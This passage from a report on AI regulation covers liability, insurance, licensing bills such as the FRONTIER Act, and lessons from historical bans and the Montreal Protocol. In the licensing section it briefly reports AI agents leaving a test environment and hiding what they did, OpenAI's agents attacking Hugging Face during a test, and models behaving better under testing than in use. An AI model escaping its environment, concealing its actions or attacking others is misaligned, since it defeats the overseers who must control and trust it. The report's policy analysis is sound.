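The groups want a court to impose something close to a capability ban without a vote in any legislature. Since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they themselves lost money or property. California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted resources to counter the unfair practice, which may help the groups. But a judge would still have to decide that building a more capable model is in itself an unfair business practice.

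The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is using similar powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

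All of these cases use what the companies have disclosed, which gives developers a reason to disclose less. A developer that publishes nothing about its incidents gives plaintiffs less evidence than one that publishes 27. American aviation regulators faced the same problem in the 1970s. The regulator generally does not punish pilots for unintentional violations if they report them within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. A similar arrangement for AI might bring in more reports, but it would have to leave victims free to sue. Compulsory reporting is the stronger protection, because failing to report would also be an offence.

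### Insurance for harms too large to pay

Governments could require developers to carry liability insurance for harms that would cost more than a developer owns. The insurer would have to pay for those harms, so it would inspect the developer and charge less for safer conduct.

In the laser torch example, the firm fits the shut-off only if it must both carry full insurance and report every injury. The shut-off costs $150,000 and makes a $10 million accident two percentage points less likely. With neither rule, it saves the firm only $20,000, because the firm owns just $2 million and victims manage to sue half the time. If the firm must carry full insurance and the insurer prices the risk exactly, the shut-off lowers the premium by 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 million = $100,000, which is still too little. If the firm must report every injury but need not carry insurance, victims manage to sue 80 percent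 of the time, but the shut-off saves the firm just 0.02 × 0.8 × $2 million = $32,000. With both rules, the saving is 0.02 × 0.8 × $10 million = $160,000, which is more than the shut-off costs.

Insurers have to be able to estimate the risk, however. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors, where the victim is easy to identify and the damage easy to count. But insurers have no loss history for pricing catastrophes. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers on the same day, and premiums from unaffected customers would not cover the claims. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

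Nuclear power offers a precedent for AI liability. Since 1957 the US has required reactor operators to buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total and leaves any further compensation to Congress. Supporters of this approach for AI like the shared pool because it gives each company a reason to watch its rivals. Critics reply that a cap is a subsidy for the worst accidents. Tran questions whether the public should underwrite a private technology whose benefits, unlike those of vaccination, may not be public goods.

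In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals that a much larger one could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If an incident did $1 million of damage and carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster, the extra payment would be 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million. Weil would also require insurance so that developers could pay. The proposal's weakness is that a jury would have to estimate the probability of disaster with little evidence, and the two sides' experts might give estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

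If no insurer would sell the cover, compulsory insurance would act as a ban on development that no legislature had debated, much as New Zealand's rule on animal tests did for new drugs. A government could avoid this by selling the cover itself, but officials would have to price a risk that private insurers had declined, and taxpayers would bear the loss if the premiums were too low.

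## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing openly gives a public authority the power to keep a product off the market, something an insurer can do unintentionally by refusing cover. Medicines are the best-known case, and advocates of AI licensing often ask for "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration.

### How a medicine gets approved

A company first tests a new molecule in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials measure safety and effectiveness in patients, and the largest enrol thousands. The company then sends the agency its trial results, manufacturing data and proposed labelling, and the agency approves or rejects the drug. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. After approval, the agency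 can order more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or withdraw the drug.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call licensing before release "approval regulation" and define it as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the product. Drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the FDA's standard for launching a drug is higher than their own, and because they want to keep the agency's trust while their other drugs await a decision.

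Most of the cost of getting a medicine approved comes from the trials, not the regulator's decision. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) cites a study of 63 medicines approved between 2009 and 2018 that estimated the median cost of bringing one to market at $985 million.

The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell report that five years after the 2008 approvals, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

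### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The FDA gained its veto in stages, mostly after disasters. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could only inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. From 1938 companies had to show the agency that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if officials raised no objection within 60 days.

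In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe also gave to pregnant women for nausea. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. In November 1961 the German maker withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, because the company had already given tablets to about 20,000 Americans in loosely supervised trials.

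Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the agency approved it. They also needed patients' informed consent for trials. The thalidomide case was a much better argument for controlling trials than for the effectiveness rule, because the drug did work as a sedative and the older safety rule had already kept it off the American market.

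### Two ways to be wrong

An approval authority can let through a harmful drug or hold back a good one. Patients injured by a bad drug often know what hurt them, and lawyers and reporters will ask who approved it, while a patient who dies because a treatment came two years late may never learn that it existed. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving too soon than approving too late.

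Both errors can be large. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The harm from delay depends on how many of the waiting drugs are good. Suppose ten drugs arrive together. Nine would each save 200 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 3,000 people before doctors noticed. A year of testing that catches the bad drug prevents those 3,000 deaths, but 9 × 200 = 1,800 people die whom the good drugs would have saved. If testing takes two years, 3,600 people die during the delay, and testing does more harm than good.

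The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs the growing market would have produced without the law, and treated the shortfall as the law's effect. He weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money that patients saved by not buying useless ones. He thought this saving was small because doctors had soon abandoned useless drugs even without the law. He concluded that the net loss was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on everything Americans spent on medicines.

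Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. In a 1978 paper, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law halved it, and something else caused the rest of the fall.

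Peltzman's belief that the market had already removed useless drugs is less well supported. After 1962 the FDA had experts re-examine medicines that it had cleared on safety alone. By 1984 they had judged 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, almost a third, ineffective.

Later evidence supports faster decisions more than it supports dropping the tests. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Guha and colleagues report that the median review time was 2.8 years for 1986 to 1992 and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Guha and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the agency saved some of that time by accepting weaker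 evidence.

### What approval would need for AI

Guha and colleagues, writing in late 2023, and Carpenter and Ezell, a year later, doubted that such a system could work for frontier models. Their doubts concerned the product, the test, the regulator and its power to refuse approval. Some of those doubts have weakened since.

Patients take the same drug that was tested in trials, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Someone therefore has to decide which changes need a new application. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI, more than 500 of which it had cleared by October 2022. It has begun to let manufacturers describe future updates in advance, so that one approval covers them.

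Legislators have since tried to write a definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and counts any later retraining towards the total. It would also have the Commerce Department define a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment. But officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold, not lower it. Guha and colleagues warned that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, and if that continues, dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

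Testing is the harder problem. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they can measure the damage across thousands of patients. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so there is no single set of conditions to test it under. Red teaming mostly finds problems that testers have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that regulators ran on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

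Testers have more evidence than they did in 2024 because the break-ins of summer 2026 produced records of several failures that had previously only been imagined, such as agents leaving a test environment and hiding what they did. Tests can now try to reproduce those failures. No comparable record exists for the worst outcomes, but the FRONTIER Act calls for auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Drug reviewers can use trial data to make that comparison, but AI auditors would have to guess the probability of a catastrophe.

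A regulator also needs staff. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and nothing similar exists for AI. Guha and colleagues doubted that the government could hire and keep enough engineers. They also warned that a single AI agency would duplicate the work of agencies that already have expertise in medicine or aviation. A congressional draft bill from June 2026 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts above the normal government scale.

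A regulator's power to refuse approval works for medicines partly because drugs are hard to sell in secret. Doctors have to prescribe them and insurers have to pay for them. An AI developer could train a model in secret or abroad, although the largest training runs need data centres whose owners would notice.

A drug that fails its trials is harmless once shelved, but someone can steal an unreleased AI model, and its developer can keep using it internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a licence required only at release would have come too late. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by covering development and internal use too.

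Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules often taught regulators what they needed for stricter ones. European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American standard over time, so the United States did not lose out to laxer countries. They concede that learning by experience is a poor plan if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

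### Large firms, free speech and who needs the licence

Licensing tends to favour large firms, which can absorb the cost of an application more easily than start-ups can. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had cut research productivity severely at smaller American drug companies. The largest companies lost some productivity too, but gained more from the weaker competition.

Some of the earliest calls for AI licensing came from the leading firms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it to the Senate in 2023, and Microsoft wanted licences for both large models and the data centres that run them. Guha and colleagues write that licensed industries often capture their regulators, citing research that links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations.

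Approval is easier to run in a concentrated industry, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that it may depend on there being few enough firms for officials to watch. Frontier AI is already concentrated because training is expensive, so a licence required only at the frontier would exclude few competitors today. The risk is that officials gradually extend the requirement to smaller developers, or that the cost of training falls while the cost of a licence does not.

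One answer is to regulate the company instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing duties on how much a developer spends on AI research. Officials could then examine how a company tests, secures and uses all its models, without having to decide whether each update is a new product. Firms that spend little on AI research would face no duties under the proposal, even if their models were highly capable.

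The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. Any firm that trains a model above the threshold must report serious incidents. Heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The heaviest apply to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Because a firm must meet both the revenue and spending figures, a laboratory that spent $8 billion on research and sold nothing would avoid the main duties, though the emergency powers would still apply to it.

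In the United States, requiring a licence to release software may also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Bernstein case over encryption left that question open. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that judges should also consider what the code makes a computer do. A trained model seems less like speech than source code does, since its parameters are billions of numbers that nobody reads. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers would have a weaker free-speech claim than a researcher who publishes the parameters.

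Licensing procedure could matter as much as the definition of speech. Officials who licensed encryption could delay without limit and keep their reasons secret. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to state in writing the factual basis for a final order against a model, and the order could lapse or be set aside.

### China and the European Union

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a safety assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials test the service and can withhold acceptance, so filing works as a licence. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

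A technical standard from February 2024 set the pass marks. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The last requirement guards against excessive caution, an error drug regulators are prone to.

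China's system shows that an authority can check hundreds of models against a written list. But much of that list concerns political content, which an examiner can recognise by reading it. Judging whether a model could help cause a catastrophe is a different kind of task. The rules also do not cover models that a company keeps for its own research.

The EU's AI Act requires checks before sale for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. For most of these, the provider assesses the system itself, declares that it complies and registers it, without needing official approval. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

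### From voluntary tests to approval in Washington

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers could decline, so the order did not create a licence. By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was describing the administration's current approach as effectively requiring approval before release. It also reported that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

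An informal approval system has the drawbacks of a licence but lacks its protections. Unless a statute sets the standard, a developer cannot know in advance what it must prove, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies the same way.

Several bills would supply a statute. They differ mainly in whether a developer needs permission or only has to submit to checks.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | MONITOR Act |
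|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | July 2026, since revised | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| Can a developer release without approval? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the government blocks the model | No |
| Government power to stop a model | Court injunctions for breaking the rules | Emergency orders | Blocking models judged unsafe | Refusing approval |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden for three years if they target model development | Kept, in the revised version | Overridden | Kept |
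| Status in early December | Discussion draft | In committee | No published text | Introduced |

The draft Great American AI Act came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office says developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check it. CAISI would license the auditors, not the models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the result as disclosure in place of government approval.

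The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, grew out of the same draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from Rep. Obernolte's office. It would require large developers to file a statement and pay a fee before operating a frontier model. This is registration rather than licensing, because officials would record the statement without judging the model. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, which is small for a company spending $1 billion on AI.

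The largest developers would also need a licensed auditor, who would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then immediately suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The suspension would also cover versions that the developer or its partners made by retraining the model, unless the Secretary decided otherwise.

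Licensing auditors lets the government use experts it could not hire itself, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act bars financial ties to the AI industry and lets officials revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turn out to be unsafe. But it also protects auditors from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe, so an auditor that missed the danger would lose little beyond its licence.

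In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led talks on a stronger bill. Developers would owe a duty of care to design products that avoid catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead the testing.

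In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups urged senators to go further by letting the government, not companies, set binding safety standards, requiring independent audits and leaving stronger state laws in place (ARI, 2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues note that both, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. The Sanders-Casar bill combines a ban with permits.

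None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the new Congress to want stricter rules but argues that these will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. That preference is hard to reconcile with the approval practice that Hashim and colleagues describe. A president who already controls releases informally might accept a statute confirming that power, or might prefer to keep it free of statutory limits.

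### Companies that license their own users

Some developers already decide who may use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI asks security professionals to verify their identity before its models help with riskier work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users in October, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

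These programmes work much like a professional licence. An applicant tells the developer who they are and how they plan to use the model, and the developer checks the answers and sets conditions. The developer can then monitor how the applicant uses the model and close the account if something looks wrong. Developers cannot do any of this with an open-weight model.

Private licensing solves some problems that public regulators cannot. The developer knows its model better than any official does, can change the license conditions within a day, and can see a breach as it happens. It can also give defenders access first, so that they can repair their software before attackers get a similarly capable model.

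However, the developer also sells the product, so it may prefer large customers or keep out a rival. An applicant it rejects usually has no right to reasons or an appeal. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the model more than a bank does but have less chance of getting it. Developers now choose whether to give such volunteers access for security work, but the draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to do so.

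The FRONTIER Act would bring vetted access further under public control. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could delay its public report, but would have to send the report to the government by the time of release. Through an emergency order, the Secretary could limit a model to particular people, purposes or channels instead of shutting it down. The Secretary could therefore require vetted access where a developer had not chosen it, and could restrict the developer's own use. Private programmes screen only customers, so they would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were working for OpenAI.

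## The conditions under which bans worked

A licence works only if an authority can judge each applicant well. A ban doesn't require officials to judge applicants, but they must be right about the product as a whole, and the rule must be hard to evade.

Whether a ban is justified depends mainly on three questions:

- Is the harm severe or irreversible?
- Does the harm continue when the rules rely on users to take care?
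- Do lawful users have an adequate alternative?

Whether it is effective depends on six more:

- Can lawmakers define the banned thing narrowly?
- Can somebody other than the offender see a breach?
- Are there few suppliers, or a choke point?
- Are the likely substitutes less harmful?
- Is demand too weak to sustain an illegal market?
- Do other countries cooperate?

Eight cases compare as follows on the six questions about effectiveness. Neither middle column includes conditions that held only in part.

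| Case | Conditions that held | Conditions that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States, 1920–33 | Narrow definition | Few suppliers, safer substitutes, weak demand | Drinking fell to about 30% of its old level, then rose to 60–70% |
| Encryption exports, United States, until 2000 | Narrow definition, few suppliers | Visible breaches, foreign cooperation | Slower spread, by an unknown amount |
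| Methamphetamine ingredients, United States, 1995 | Narrow definition, choke point | Weak demand | Hospital admissions halved, then returned to about their old level within 18 months |
| Chemical weapons, worldwide, since 1997 | Foreign cooperation, weak demand in most countries | Narrow definition, few suppliers of chlorine | Members destroyed all 72,304 declared tonnes; Syria went on using chlorine |
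| Slot machines, Norway, 2007 | Narrow definition, visible breaches, safer substitutes, weak demand | Few suppliers, foreign cooperation | Players fell from 18.7% to 1.5% of the population |
| Pesticides, Sri Lanka, 2008–11 | Narrow definition, choke point at import, weak demand | None clearly | Pesticide suicides fell by 50% and all suicides by 21% by 2015 |
| Original OxyContin tablet, United States, 2010 (withdrawn by its maker) | Narrow definition, one supplier | Safer substitutes, weak demand | Heroin deaths replaced the opioid deaths prevented |
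| New psychoactive substances, United Kingdom, 2016 | Visible breaches by shops | Narrow definition, few suppliers, weak demand | Past-year use fell from 0.7% to 0.4%; street dealers took over some of the trade |

### What made a ban worth its cost

Chemical weapons are the best example of severe, irreversible harm justifying a ban, since a nerve agent kills people who never chose the risk. Alcohol is the weakest example because, although its harm was also large and sometimes permanent, millions of people valued drinking, and a heavy tax might have prevented much of the harm.

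A trial of lockable pesticide containers in Sri Lanka had no detectable effect on poisonings, which is the clearest evidence that rules relying on users' care can fail. Finland complicates the case for bans, because suicides involving an insecticide fell sharply after the country began requiring a licence for it in 1960, without a ban. When users don't take enough care, warnings and voluntary limits are probably not enough, but restricting who can buy the product may be.

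Sri Lankan farmers had other pesticides, and their harvests did not measurably fall. Norwegian gamblers had no legal slot machines for a time, yet more than half of the regular players in one small study were pleased that the machines were gone. The lack of an alternative matters less when users would rather not have the product within reach.

The only one of these conditions that seems strictly necessary is that lighter rules must be much less effective than a ban could be. Otherwise the ban sacrifices lawful benefits for little gain. Severe harm and adequate alternatives can compensate for each other. Nerve agents need no lawful replacement because almost nobody has a lawful use for them. A ban on something less dangerous can still be worthwhile if people lose very little.

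### What made a ban hard to get round

Bans generally need a narrow definition of what they prohibit. Sri Lanka's ban named three products, so importers and customs officers knew exactly what to stop. The main exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers any toxic chemical held for a hostile purpose, though its inspectors work mostly from lists of named chemicals.

Being able to see breaches of a ban is little use unless someone can punish them. Visibility helped most in Norway, where anyone could see a slot machine in a grocery shop. It helped least in Syria, whose forces kept using chlorine after investigators had identified them.

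Sri Lanka also had the most useful choke point, because officials could control the pesticides through import quotas. American officials found a choke point for methamphetamine too, but customers still wanted the drug, and its makers soon found other sources of ingredients.

The outcome for OxyContin depended on substitutes, because people who were already misusing it switched to heroin. In Sri Lanka, a deadly substitute was only a setback, because the government banned it too. Officials can keep banning substitutes if there are only a few of them.

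Strong demand kept American bootleggers in business throughout Prohibition. British demand for legal highs also supported street dealers after they were banned, but use still fell, so an illegal market does not always cancel a ban's gains.

French Guiana shows most clearly why foreign cooperation matters, because people there can still get the banned herbicide from neighbouring countries. Norway's gambling restrictions worked for several years without such cooperation. Foreign gambling websites stayed open, but the number of Norwegians using them rose little at first.

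A ban can work only if substitutes do less harm than the ban prevents. Weak demand is nearly necessary for a large and lasting effect. Demand was weak in Norway, Sri Lanka and most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the gains from the methamphetamine operation and Prohibition shrank because it was not. Narrow definitions, choke points and foreign cooperation helped, but each was absent from some successful bans. Breaches don't need to be as visible when hardly anyone wants the product, because officials have fewer of them to find.

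Eight hand-picked cases cannot settle which conditions made bans work. With nine conditions to choose from, someone who already knows the results can explain almost any outcome. Researchers also tend to study dramatic bans, and the measures of success differ from case to case.

### The ozone layer as a test

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The treaty is not one of the eight cases, but it is well known, which makes it a less demanding test than an obscure treaty would be.

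The ban on CFCs met all three conditions for justification. CFCs survive in the atmosphere for decades, and using a spray can carefully does not prevent the harm. Lawful users also had alternatives, because industry developed substitutes that it could sell at a profit. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) lists those substitutes among the common explanations for the treaty's success, along with the manageable number of sources and financial aid from richer countries.

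Most of the conditions for effectiveness were also met. The treaty lists specific chemicals, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Members may not trade the listed chemicals with non-members, which gave governments a reason to join. In November 2026 members agreed to continue helping developing countries comply, with a $695 million fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The Secretariat reports that governments have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

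Substitutes were the weak point of the phase-out. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals, do not destroy ozone but are potent greenhouse gases. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to cut HFCs as well. Even so, Solomon and colleagues report that by 2010 the original phase-out was preventing emissions equivalent to about 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

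The treaty also had the advantage of being gradual. It began with small cuts in CFC production, and members tightened them to a complete phase-out as the science and the substitutes improved. Sri Lanka's shrinking import quotas similarly gave farmers time to switch products. Phasing in a ban lets officials find out whether the alternatives are good enough before legal supply ends.

### How scientists found the illegal CFC-11

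Governments had agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and they reported almost no production of CFC-11, which is used to make foam, from 2006 on. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, checked those reports against air samples from remote sites around the world.

CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average, so natural processes destroy about 1.7 percent of it each year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by only 0.85 percent a year, so emissions were replacing about half of the loss. Those emissions were not proof of cheating, because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking CFC-11. But as those leaks shrank, the concentration should have fallen faster. Instead, it fell by only 0.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2017, which means emissions were replacing about three-quarters of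 the loss.

Other evidence suggested a new source in the northern hemisphere. The difference in concentration between north and south grew by half. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn samples high in CFC-11 were also high in industrial gases from eastern Asia, which had not happened before 2013. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of that rise.

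The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then sent researchers to China posing as buyers. According to a summary of its report *Blowing it* (2018), 18 factories in ten provinces admitted using CFCs, and traders said that most foam makers preferred CFC-11 because it was better and cheaper. A later analysis of air measurements traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Nobody has identified the source of the rest.

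China announced new inspections and stricter enforcement. Inspectors found very little CFC-11 compared with what the air samples implied, although the authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global emissions nevertheless fell by 26 percent between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the rise. The fall came before the pandemic closed factories. The researchers credit stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. The timing fits that explanation, but the air samples cannot show why a factory stopped.

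New foam containing the gas will keep leaking and causing damage for years after the illegal production ends. Montzka and colleagues estimate the extra amount stored by 2020 at between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes.

NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, from the US agency that runs one of the sampling networks, calls the production of this banned gas the first known substantive violation of the treaty. The breach supports the condition about demand, since the gas was better and cheaper than its substitute and found buyers even after most of the world had given it up. It also broadens what counts as a visible breach, because scientists independent of the offenders could detect the gas thousands of kilometres away, even though nobody could see it leaving the factories.

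That detection was partly luck, because the treaty relies on governments to report their own production. Solomon and colleagues want members to make atmospheric monitoring an official part of the treaty and use the treaty's stronger compliance measures. In November 2026 members discussed new monitoring stations and action against illegal trade, but could not agree on either. Two months earlier, the World Meteorological Organization had warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

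Exemptions also leave a gap. Companies may still make some of the listed chemicals as ingredients for other chemicals, on the assumption that little escapes. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region still emitted 7,600 tonnes a year of one such ingredient, carbon tetrachloride, more than a decade after the chemical's other uses were phased out.

### How often treaties achieve their aims

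Few treaties have done as well. A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues gathered the quantitative research on treaties between more than two countries. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier told Nautilus that only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for a combined analysis.

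In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency had no such link. They also found signs that treaties work less well when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because reaching consensus weakens the terms.

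A treaty banning a product may not work even if many governments sign it. But when a treaty has no measurable effect, it may have failed, or nobody may have studied it well. Governments may also accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. An average across treaties can also hide a success like the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that also limits trade. In the CFC-11 case, public exposure and China's own inspectors brought about the change without any international sanction.

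### Technologies that societies left alone

Some of the most successful restraint leaves little evidence because the product was never built. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, lists examples. Governments began or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

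Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember failures of arms control more readily than weapons that were never built. This argument also corrects a bias in the eight cases, which all concern products that people already used. A ban is easier before an industry and its customers exist, because nobody loses a job or has to give up a habit.

It is hard to know why a project stopped. Maas suggests that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but limited batteries are at least as good an explanation. If a technology was too expensive or did not work, we can learn little from its absence about whether governments can give up one that is cheap and useful. Maas has listed about 160 possible cases and says that many need much more analysis.

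His examples suggest that restraint is easier when development takes a long time and earns nothing along the way, when one institution controls the work, or when the public dislikes the idea. He judged in 2022 that these features were weak or absent in AI.

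## AI bans already in force

Governments have banned some AI products and uses. The best-studied ban is Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT, because it began suddenly and neighbouring countries had no similar ban.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

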